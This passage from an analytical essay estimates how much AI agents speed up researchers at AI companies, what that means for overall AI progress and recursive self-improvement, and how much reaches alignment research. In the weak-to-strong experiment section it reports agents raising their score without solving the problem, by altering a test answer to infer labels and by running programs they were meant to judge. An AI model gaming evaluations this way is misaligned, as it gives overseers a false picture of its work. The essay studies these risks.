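The term in square brackets is zero when ln *M* = 2, or *M* ≈ 7.39. At *M* = 8 it is only 0.08, so raising the elasticity by 1 changes the uplift by about 2%. If code output rose to 20 times its old level, the same approximation would give a change of about 45%. An estimate based on next year's figures may therefore depend much more on the elasticity than this one does.

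### Why strict complements would cap code at 2x

At one extreme, code and other work might be useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Amdahl's ceiling then applies. If a researcher spent half her time coding and code became instant, she could at most double her other work, so she could use at most twice as much code. In general, if coding took a share β of her time, she could use at most 1/(1 − β) times as much code.

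Anthropic's 8x is far above that limit, so Kwa infers that code and thinking can't be strict complements. He also thinks Anthropic's contributors probably spend more than 17% of their time coding and that AI makes each hour of coding less than 23 times as productive. If so, the table implies an elasticity of at least 0.5.

That is twice the value of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated from GitHub. The two numbers measure slightly different things, since the GitHub estimate concerns the stages of making software and the other concerns how researchers divide their week. But if we put 0.25 into Kwa's equations, an 8x rise in code requires AI to make coding about 270 times as fast, with researchers spending less than 2% of their time on it, which is hard to believe. Either code can replace other work more easily in research than in ordinary software production, or much of the 8x is code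 that a researcher maximising useful output would not have produced.

Kwa infers the elasticity by assuming that researchers allocate their time well, so the method can't distinguish between these explanations. Someone who was already confident that the elasticity is low could conclude from the same figures that researchers allocate their time badly.

### How well the estimate holds up

The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of time researchers used to spend coding. With β at one third, an 8x rise in code gives an uplift of exactly 2x. Kwa says he is very uncertain about β and that a fuller analysis should vary it. The table varies β for the Cobb-Douglas version and also shows what happens if some of the additional code does not count. The middle row allows for longer code, and the bottom row for both longer and less useful code, as explained below.

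| Increase in useful code | Coding was 30% of time | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8x | 1.9x | 2.8x | 4.3x |
| 4.4x | 1.6x | 2.1x | 2.8x |
| 2.5x | 1.3x | 1.6x | 1.9x |

AI often uses more lines than a person would to do the same thing. In METR's first developer trial, ten developers completed issues both with and without AI, and they added about 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed. Kwa calls this figure "sketchy" because the 95% interval runs from 1.22x to 2.57x and the models dated from early 2025. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code by the old standard. Pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied contained many more lines but changed no more files, which the researchers think may reflect wordier code. This gives some indirect support for correcting the line count.

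Kwa doubts that code length could account for much more than a factor of two. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when he thinks AI already wrote most of it, then 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. In his experience the newer models are not much wordier than earlier ones, so most of the later growth must have another cause. He admits he could be wrong about this, because people may stop reading code when it takes very little effort to produce, and then nobody will notice how long it has become.

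Kwa also expects AI to speed up low-stakes code, such as a quick plot, more than high-stakes code, where a mistake could ruin a large experiment. In a second model, he assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If low-stakes code took half of all coding time before AI, an 8x rise in lines implies speedups of 22.6x on low-stakes code and 2.8x on high-stakes code, and a researcher uplift of 2.49x. Other plausible shares give uplifts between 2.33x and 2.66x. Combining this model with the correction for longer code gives uplifts between 1.84x and 2.08x.

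Some code comes from Cadillac tasks and is barely worth having. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a statistical analysis that someone redid in full as a single sanity check. He argues that even these must have some value. If a researcher sensibly chooses to spend one hour with AI on a task that would take 25 hours by hand, the result must be worth at least as much as an hour of her ordinary work. That sets a very low minimum, 4% of the value of 25 hours of ordinary work.

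Extra code may not yield proportionally more finished work if engineers write it partly for fun or because managers admire high code counts. Kwa expects this problem to get worse as the tools improve, whereas wordy code should inflate the count by a roughly constant factor. Anthropic says it does not reward people for how many lines they write, which removes the most direct incentive, but staff could still value a measure their employer publicises.

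The 8x is an average over everyone who wrote any merged code in the past twelve months, and this definition of a contributor could distort it in either direction. The average falls if sales staff have begun to submit small changes, and rises without anybody doing more if occasional contributors have stopped coding, though Kwa considers the latter unlikely. A few people running many agents could also account for a large part of the 8x. Anthropic attributes the figure to "the typical engineer", but a mean alone does not show what a typical engineer merged.

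The Cobb-Douglas estimate would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x if AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as productive. Kwa thinks coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2x, and he considers 2.5x a reasonable central estimate. Anthropic says AI has not doubled the company's overall pace of progress, which is compatible with Kwa's estimate because that pace also depends on computing power.

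Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who worked on the developer trials, accepts that an uplift of 2x is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one measure. Rush suggests AI code might be 1.5 times as long and about half of the extra code might be worth very little. He puts the real increase in code closer to 2.5x, which corresponds to an uplift of about 1.6x when coding was half the job.

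The GitHub data provide a rough test of Kwa's method on other people. Claude Code adopters in the study by Demirer and colleagues changed 10.8 times as many lines of code as they would have without it. If coding had taken half their time, Kwa's simplest formula would predict 3.3 times as much finished work. They opened about 2.5 times as many pull requests but published only 1.3 times as many releases. The comparison is unfair in some ways, since many of these people were occasional contributors and releases take time to appear. Even so, their code output rose more than Anthropic's, while their releases rose much less than their code output. This is a reason to prefer the lower estimates until there is better evidence.

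Anthropic could provide some of that evidence from its own records. Kwa suggests measuring how its researchers now divide their time, which would narrow down the elasticity. Reviewers could also take a sample of old and new code, strip each piece down to the lines it needed, and judge whether the research had used the result. That would let them replace the 8x with an estimate of how much useful code had increased.

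## How faster researchers change the pace of AI progress

The tools that speed up alignment research also speed up work on more capable, and potentially more dangerous, AI. Alignment researchers will therefore get more done before a dangerous capability arrives only if AI speeds up their work more than it speeds up AI progress as a whole. Suppose the capability is three years away at the old pace. If AI makes overall progress 1.2x as fast, developers will reach it in two and a half years. If alignment research also becomes 1.2x as fast, researchers will do three years' worth of work in that time, the same as without AI. If it becomes 1.5x as fast, they will do 3.75 years' worth.

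Some people at AI companies worry about the pace of progress. In September 2026, OpenAI described how AI was accelerating its research. The same weekend, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Kwa converted researcher uplift into R&D speedup with Greenblatt's rule of thumb:

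R&D speedup = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Labour here means serial researcher uplift, and compute means growth in the computing power available for experiments. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace of research. With computing power fixed, doubling the pace requires a researcher uplift of about 3.5x.

The formula covers only research on algorithms, meaning ways to get more capability from the same computing power. Developers also improve models by training them with more of it. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. Faster researchers speed up only the first part, so

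overall speedup = 2/3 × R&D speedup + 1/3.

By this estimate, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast if every employee worked four times as fast, and twice as fast if every employee worked about 5.3 times as fast.

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and also finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies that range to three estimates of uplift at Anthropic, with computing power fixed.

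| Serial researcher uplift | R&D speedup, exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 | Overall AI progress, exponent 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x (Greenblatt's guess) | 1.14x | 1.27x | 1.36x | 1.18x |
| 2.83x (Kwa's simplest model) | 1.37x | 1.77x | 2.07x | 1.51x |
| 4x (staff survey, at face value) | 1.52x | 2.14x | 2.64x | 1.76x |

The exponent matters about as much as the uplift. An uplift of 2.83x with the lowest exponent has the same effect on research as 1.55x with the highest.

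In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine an AI company with the same total computing power as today's leaders but fewer researchers and less time to work. If that company would make much less progress on algorithms, then a company with a large, fast automated workforce should make much more. For example, if progress is proportional to researchers' speed raised to the power of 0.55, researchers working at half speed would make about 68% as much progress.

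The analogy may not hold in both directions, because slow researchers would leave some computing power idle, while fast ones might run out of it. If computing power and labour had an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, with the same weights as in Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.83x would speed up research by only 1.55x, and even unlimited labour could not speed it up by more than 2.2x. Greenblatt thinks his formula is closer to the truth, at least until one of the inputs has grown about thirtyfold. The evidence can't yet settle how easily labour can substitute for computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that one attempt to estimate the elasticity from relative prices was inconclusive.

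### What Greenblatt's 1.6x refers to

In an often-quoted estimate from Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt put the speedup at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6x at the start of April, up from 1.4x at the start of the year. This is a serial speedup for research engineering, which includes deciding what to build and meeting other engineers as well as writing code, but not the rest of a researcher's work. He thought the speedup on the tasks people were then doing was higher and might be anywhere from 3x to 20x, because they had moved towards tasks where AI helps most.

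In the same post he estimated that overall AI progress was only 1.15x to 1.2x as fast as it would have been without AI. Engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for only part of progress. Even if all research labour had sped up by 1.6x, his later formula would give an overall speedup of 1.2x.

Greenblatt made these estimates before Claude Mythos Preview was announced. Afterwards he put the speedup at 1.75x for engineering and 1.55x for all labour. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, later cited his private estimate of 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole. People sometimes confuse these quantities. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives 1.6x as Greenblatt's estimate for "labour productivity", which sounds broader than engineering. The difference is small in this case, but someone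 who mistook 1.6x for the speedup of AI progress itself would overstate the gain at least threefold.

### When faster progress feeds on itself

Greenblatt's formula describes the pace of research at one moment, but not how that pace changes afterward. As developers use up the easier ideas, each further improvement takes more effort. But better algorithms also yield more capable models, which help developers find the next improvements. Cunningham and eight other economists built a model to work out which effect is stronger.

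They measure algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. If developers can reach the same level with a third as much, efficiency has tripled. Efficiency and computing power together determine how capable models are, and capable models help researchers raise efficiency further. The economists describe each link by an elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when an input rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power if

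*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

- *a* is how much a 1% gain in efficiency directly changes the rate of further improvement, leaving aside any help from better models.
- *b* is how much a 1% gain in AI capability raises the rate of improvement.
- *c* is how much a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability.

The threshold is one because growth is measured as a percentage. When algorithms are 1% better, the next year's improvement has to be 1% larger to keep the same growth rate. Suppose *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.2 and *c* is 2. The sum is 0.8, so growth gradually slows unless developers keep adding staff or computing power. If *b* rises to 0.4, the sum is 1.2 and each round of progress speeds up the next.

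In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found *a* to be well below one, which is why steady progress has taken ever more research effort. For AI progress to accelerate, the loop through AI capability would have to make up the difference. Fully automating research would not guarantee that, since automated researchers could also run out of easy ideas. The elasticities can also change, so any acceleration may not last.

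A one-off speedup is therefore different from a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which implies that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. If AI raised research effort by 1.77x once, with no further increase, efficiency would end up 1.77x as high as it would otherwise have been, a lead of about six months when efficiency triples every year. Developers would reach dangerous capabilities sooner, but progress would return to its old rate.

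### Nine per cent against fifteen

To see whether today's loop is strong enough, the economists measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. In Epoch's data, a model trained with 2.7 times as much computing power scores about 6.5 points higher. The economists assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power, so one point corresponds to algorithms that are about 15% more efficient.

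Research effort and efficiency have grown at the same rate, so after a 15% gain in efficiency, developers need about 15% more effort to maintain their rate of progress. Progress therefore accelerates if one extra ECI point makes research more than 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's progress would accelerate if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than 15%.

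To estimate the observed effect, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave researchers no uplift at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a 4x uplift by the time of Opus 4.8, the figure from Anthropic's staff survey. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point. They think 4x is very likely an overestimate, which would make 9% too high.

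A second reason the 9% is probably too high is that the 4x describes what people produce, while the condition concerns total research effort, which also depends on computing power. If Greenblatt's formula is right, a 4x uplift multiplies research effort by only 2.14, or about 5% per point. His own uplift estimate of 1.55x raises it by about 1.5% per point.

The comparison could also go the other way, because the 9% is an average over a period when the tools were improving quickly. According to Todd, Anthropic's researchers reported in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had made them 2x as productive at the median and 2.5x at the mean, compared with the later figure of 4x for Mythos Preview. If these figures are taken at face value, a doubling between the two models would exceed 15% per point if they were less than about five points apart. The survey answers are too rough to establish that the effect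 per point rose this much, but they illustrate how an average could hide such a rise. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is probably rising.

The other is the threshold itself, which depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The economists used an estimate of 3x a year but list several others. If research effort still tripled annually, those estimates would change the threshold as follows:

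| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5x (initial training, at the largest scale) | 18% |
| 3x (initial training; the paper's choice) | 15% |
| 3.5x (all stages of development) | 13% |
| 10x (all stages of development) | 7% |

At 10x a year, the threshold would be between the observed 9% and the 5% figure that accounts for computing power. The loop is probably still too weak to sustain an acceleration, but only by a small margin.

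The economists say they have "almost no evidence" on how strongly research effort responds to capability, because studies of uplift rarely report how much more capable one model was than another. They also assumed that research effort grew steadily, but OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. If effort grew faster than they assumed, each unit of effort produced less progress, and the threshold would be higher. In a research note, two of the paper's authors, who work at METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

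*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes a similar threshold, treating the problem somewhat like the spread of a disease. Its "reproduction number" compares how much a gain in capability adds to research productivity in the next round with how quickly progress gets harder. When the number is above one, gains grow from one round to the next. Burtsev shows that the speed of progress alone is not enough to tell whether the number is above one, because heavy spending can produce rapid progress below the threshold, and progress just above it may at first look like ordinary growth.

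The time it takes to build a new model also limits how fast gains can multiply. If each gain led to another that was 20% larger after a six-month development cycle, gains would grow by at most 44% a year, however many researchers were at work. When companies learn from each other's advances, the industry as a whole can be above the threshold even if no single company is, so one company's figures could look reassuring while the industry accelerated.

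### What could stop the loop

Computing power is the most obvious constraint. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Researchers who generate more ideas need more experiments to test them. Some algorithmic improvements also help mainly in very large training runs, so their benefit could stall if those runs stopped growing. The paper illustrates this with an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the available computing power.

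Acceleration may also come in spurts. Suppose that training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, the total would only halve. Some parts also have limits on how much they can improve. Low-level code that already runs at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

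Another possibility is that AI speeds up work where success is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, without improving much elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* provides some evidence for this. It reports faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields, which companies have targeted in training. It found no similar speedup on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems that models attempt without external tools, though Epoch AI had too little earlier data to be confident. A narrow acceleration could still be dangerous, because improvements to algorithms are also often easy to check, and a breakthrough there might carry over to other abilities.

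Some of these constraints may loosen over time, because more capable AI brings in revenue that pays for more computing power and data. The 15% threshold excludes this feedback loop, partly because the economists expect it to be slower than the one through research.

### Anthropic's test for a doubling

Anthropic's own threshold for concern is a sustained doubling of the overall pace of its AI progress that is attributable to AI. In the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, the company described the acceleration as "well short of" that and concentrated in engineering rather than research judgment. Kwa, who quotes the passage, notes that Anthropic has not published its method.

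This is consistent with large gains for individual researchers. In Greenblatt's model, even the survey's 4x uplift gives an overall speedup of only 1.76x. But this also makes the test insensitive, since researchers would need an uplift of more than 5x before it showed a doubling. If Anthropic applied the test only to research on algorithms, the uplift needed would be about 3.5x, which Kwa thinks would basically require AI to do more than 90% of the coding.

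Anthropic considers the threshold much further away, estimating in its system card that doubling overall progress in this way would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. If the observed uplift is the survey's 4x, the required uplift would be 40x, which Redwood Research's Greenblatt finds very hard to believe. In his model, a 40x requirement would imply a labour exponent of about 0.25, below any value he calls plausible, and even an exponent of 0.3 would lower the requirement to 21x. The disagreement could be about how much research depends on computing power, or Anthropic may consider the 4x a loose impression that doesn't correspond to serial uplift.

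Greenblatt also objects to how the card interprets its evidence. Anthropic argued that if AI had caused a recent improvement in its models, earlier models would have been responsible, not the one under assessment. Greenblatt thinks this supports the opposite conclusion, because if weaker models had already sped up research noticeably, a stronger one should speed it up more. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* made a related criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, saying that the company's overall argument overlooked the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating all of it.

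The test also excludes growth in computing power, which matters just as much to how soon dangerous capabilities arrive. Kwa says computing power is tripling every year, and with Greenblatt's exponents that alone raises research effort by about 1.6x a year. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.52x, research effort would be 5.1 times as high, but AI assistance would account for only a factor of two. The growing difficulty of finding new ideas would offset some of this increase. Still, a company could stay below its threshold for AI-caused acceleration while its total research effort grew greatly.

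### How much of the work AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index that rates its research and engineering tasks from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. The ratings are based on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises.

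In *AI is now building AI*, Raj reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and no measured area had reached AL5. At AL3, AI does large pieces of work under close human direction. That is closer to how people would work in a tool period, when they would hold back much of the work the index counts as AI-led.

The rise from under 1% to 26% is in the share of work that Claude leads, which doesn't directly show how much faster researchers have become. If those tasks used to take 26% of researchers' time and now take none, researchers would be 1.35x as fast by Amdahl's law. Greenblatt's formula would convert that to an R&D speedup of about 1.18x. The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work. It could be smaller if many of the tasks Claude leads are ones that nobody would have done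 by hand, or if checking its work takes a lot of time.

Some evidence suggests that AI is beginning to help with judgment as well as execution. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic compared AI with human researchers at making decisions about AI research. Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, while the models Anthropic had released in 2025 did so 50% of the time. If that carries over to real projects, the part of the job assumed to be fixed under Amdahl's law will start to shrink. But making single decisions in a test is easier than running a research programme, and in its system card for the model, Anthropic placed most of the acceleration in engineering.

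### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, describes how the company's researchers use AI and announces that it has met a goal from the previous autumn, to have an automated "research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* explains that OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

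A milestone of this kind describes what a system can do, not how much faster the company's research goes. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* compares the system to an extra layer around the human researchers, who decide what needs doing and give agents separate pieces of it. OpenAI also measured its agents' work in workdays, but eWeek points out that this measures how much work people hand over rather than how many researchers the agents could replace. If an agent does three days of work on an experiment that a researcher would have skipped, the count goes up by three days, but the research may hardly advance.

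Spending on coding agents is also an imperfect measure of research progress. Willison (2026) highlighted a chart of the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on these agents, which rose from close to zero in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Most of the increase came in about a month, and Willison guesses that staff had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. Such a steep rise suggests researchers found the new agents useful. But a more expensive model would raise spending even if researchers gave it the same work, and spending four times as much doesn't necessarily produce four times as much research.

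These figures are all consistent with an overall speedup well below 2x. Anthropic's staff can merge eight times as much code and let Claude lead a quarter of the work while AI progress is perhaps 1.2x to 1.5x as fast as it would be without AI assistance. The lower half of that range is the safer guess because the upper end comes from Kwa's simplest model, in which every extra line of code counts as much as the existing ones.

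The companies could narrow the range without revealing much. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. The answers would be opinions, but they would provide direct evidence about the exponents in Greenblatt's formula, which are now based mostly on judgment. A stronger test would randomly vary how much labour and computing power some teams get, and could use AI labour in place of human labour to reduce the cost.

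## How much of the speedup reaches alignment research

AI assistance helps alignment research catch up with AI progress only if it speeds up alignment work more than it speeds up AI progress as a whole. Nobody appears to have published a trial or survey that measures how much faster alignment researchers work with AI.

The closest evidence on alignment research comes from METR's staff, who do safety work, though much of it is evaluation rather than alignment research. They reported the smallest gains of any subgroup in METR's survey. The transcript study in METR (2026) covered only their work with Claude Code. The survey also included many researchers outside METR, but METR compared subgroups by AI use, experience and employer, not by research field.

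AI companies could fill this gap with fairly little effort. Chan and colleagues suggest that they survey their staff and compare the gains of safety teams with those of teams that work on pre-training, the initial and largest stage of training a model. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* lists the measures that Anthropic and OpenAI have reported so far. These include productivity per contributor and, at OpenAI, the pace of experiments and how often agents need human help, but none compares safety teams with others.

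### An estimate that fell from 3–5x to 1.5–2x

In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, an interpretability researcher gave a detailed estimate for one alignment project. Interpretability researchers study how a neural network produces its outputs, and this one worked on parameter decomposition, which tries to split a network's weights into simpler parts that people can understand.

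The team had spent most of its time repeating a cycle. They trained small "toy" models with many combinations of settings, studied the results to find what was going wrong, then either tried more settings or changed the training method. They had more than 20 loss functions (formulas for the error that training reduces) and other details to compare. Trying every combination at once would have taken too long and produced more results than anyone could easily interpret.

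The researcher thought a large fleet of agents could each repeat this loop a few times, while people reviewed a shortlist of results and decided where to look next. The models of the time could not design good loss functions, but even a flawed suggestion might help a person see the underlying problem. The researcher estimated that 6 to 12 months of improvements to tooling alone could make the work 3 to 5 times as fast as it had been a year earlier. Somewhat more capable models that were still safe to use might bring a 10x speedup.

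Two months later, the researcher cut the estimate to 1.5–2x. The team had moved from toy models to real ones. Training runs now took more than three hours instead of less than one, the metrics were less clear, and people had to think harder about which variants were worth trying. The researcher still believed 3–5x was right for the old work, but had generalised too far from it. The new estimate includes the effect of up to a year of further tooling, yet it is no higher than the speedup the researcher first credited to tools from the previous month or two.

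The same tools can speed up research on a real model much less than research on a toy model, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose one round of the research loop on a toy model takes half an hour of training, three hours of routine work and half an hour of thinking. Agents that do the routine work ten times as fast shorten the round from 4 hours to 1.3, a speedup of 3.1x. On a real model, suppose training takes three hours, routine work still takes three, and thinking takes two. The same agents shorten that round from 8 hours to 5.3, a speedup of 1.5x. The gap between the two speedups would be smaller if the researcher had other useful work to do during training.

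Both estimates are one person's guesses about one project, and nobody timed the work. A commenter on the essay agreed that researchers waste a lot of time on menial tasks, but doubted that these were easy to automate and preferred building better infrastructure to handing work to agents. The researcher, however, considered this project more conceptual than most safety work and expected other projects to gain more. Part of the estimated gain also depends on agents completing several rounds on their own, which people would restrict in a tool period.

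### A forecast for ten research areas

AI assistance may speed up alignment research more or less than other AI research, depending on how the work differs. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* compares five areas of safety research with five areas of capabilities research and forecasts which will reach a 10x speedup first. The forecaster scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for work that should be easier for AI to speed up. The weighted averages were 5.21 for safety and 6.45 for capabilities.

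Averaging the scores for each factor shows where the gap comes from. The last column gives the number of points each factor adds to the lead of capabilities research.

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Low dependence on computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
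| Low risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |

Safety research's biggest disadvantage is weak feedback. Researchers trying to make training more efficient can measure whether it uses less computing power, and that area scores 9.12 for feedback. Alignment theorists may have no test that shows whether an idea is right, and theory scores 1.38. Safety research's lower need for computing power is an advantage of almost the same size. Extra labour helps less when researchers are waiting for large training runs, as they often are in pre-training, while theorists hardly need computing power.

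Alignment theory still comes last, at 4.04, and it would score only 1.6 without the computing factor, on which it gets the maximum of 10. Scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, scores 4.76. Interpretability scores 5.53, AI control (safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to evade them) scores 5.78, and evaluations of dangerous capabilities score 5.93. All three are slightly above pre-training algorithms, at 5.37, but the other four capabilities areas score between 6.21 and 7.35.

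The scores are given to two decimal places, but the method is not that precise. The forecaster spent about a week on the project, chose the weights by judgment, and blended personal scores with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Capabilities would still lead slightly if feedback had no weight, and the weight on computing power would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4 for safety to tie. But doubling the weight on computing power while halving the weight on feedback would put safety ahead by 0.35 points, and no data show that those weights are worse.

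The scores also don't convert into speedups. Greenblatt's rule of thumb better shows how much computing power could matter. If the labour exponent for alignment were 0.8 instead of the 0.55 in his formula, because the work needs less computing power, a 1.35x uplift would speed up research as much as a 1.55x uplift does at 0.55. Alignment researchers could then each gain less from AI and still keep pace with research on algorithms. Nobody has estimated the exponent for alignment, and it would probably be lower for experiments on large models than for theory.

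A commenter objected that the forecast assumes capabilities research needs little taste or creativity. That may be true of improving today's language models but not of inventing the transformer, the design behind them. The forecaster agreed that the results would matter less if progress came from a different kind of system. The sabotage factor may also penalize safety research too heavily while AI is only a tool, since an AI without goals of its own would have no motive for sabotage. Dropping that factor narrows the gap from 1.24 points to 0.94.

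One of the forecaster's recommendations is to reframe more safety problems so that researchers can try to raise a numerical score. Anthropic has tested how far AI agents can get on such problems.

### Agents on safety problems that have a score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The strong model had to learn which of two chatbot replies people preferred, using labels from a much smaller model that were often wrong.

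The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered. If the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels, a method that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 within five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000.

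These figures show that the agents were productive, but they don't measure the speedup. At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Nobody tested how long people would have needed to reach 0.97, or whether they could have.

The agents needed some human direction. They made faster progress when the researchers started each one on a different line of research; otherwise they soon converged on a few approaches. They also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. One trick was to change the answer to a single test question and infer the correct label from whether the score rose. On a coding version of the task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and they recommend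 testing agents' ideas on entirely new data.

The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. The researchers tried a third on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but its half-point gain was within the noise. They suspect they had not adapted it well enough.

Anthropic later called this the first demonstration of Claude running "an open-ended research project end to end". The agents designed their own experiments, but people chose the problem and the measure of success. Wen and colleagues are more careful, noting that a task with this kind of score is unlike most alignment research today.

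### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried the approach on ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and helping with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. Each method got about half an hour of training on one GPU.

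The agents tried to raise a model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, a method was scored by the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that it closed. Its overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that left any benchmark score unimproved got zero overall. A separate system rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and another Claude model read the code to block shortcuts such as training on benchmark questions.

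According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. All ten methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had not seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. These results are stronger evidence of real improvement than high scores on the original benchmarks would be.

The check on general abilities used an instruction-following test with so few questions that it could detect only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. Chen and colleagues say the check can rule out a collapse but cannot show that abilities are unchanged.

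The team also asked 28 researchers for ideas. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, 2.5 years on average, and had published on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to propose a method, and the team implemented their 30 proposals, which covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average.

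The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Trying that many methods and keeping the best is a large advantage, and some of the winning margin will be luck. On deception, Anthropic's headline comparison is that agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the 20% is an average over six researchers. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues see the comparison as support for a division of labour, not as a direct contest. People would choose the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine them.

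The 30 runs in which an agent started from a researcher's idea did not produce better results than the 30 in which it did not. Every run began with a survey of published methods, so this does not show that human ideas are unnecessary. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals used the same published technique. The agents may have needed no further guidance because people had already worked out what to measure and roughly what to try.

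In a more realistic test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Here the agents optimised the same automated audit that produced the final score, so the comparison is weaker evidence of how the two models would behave elsewhere.

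Another version of the paper has a narrower and more accurate title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Chen and colleagues expect the work to become harder when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark, or appears only after days of work by an agent. Each experiment would then take much longer, and alignment might improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. The interpretability team had a milder version of this problem when it moved to real models.

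### Agents on questions without a score

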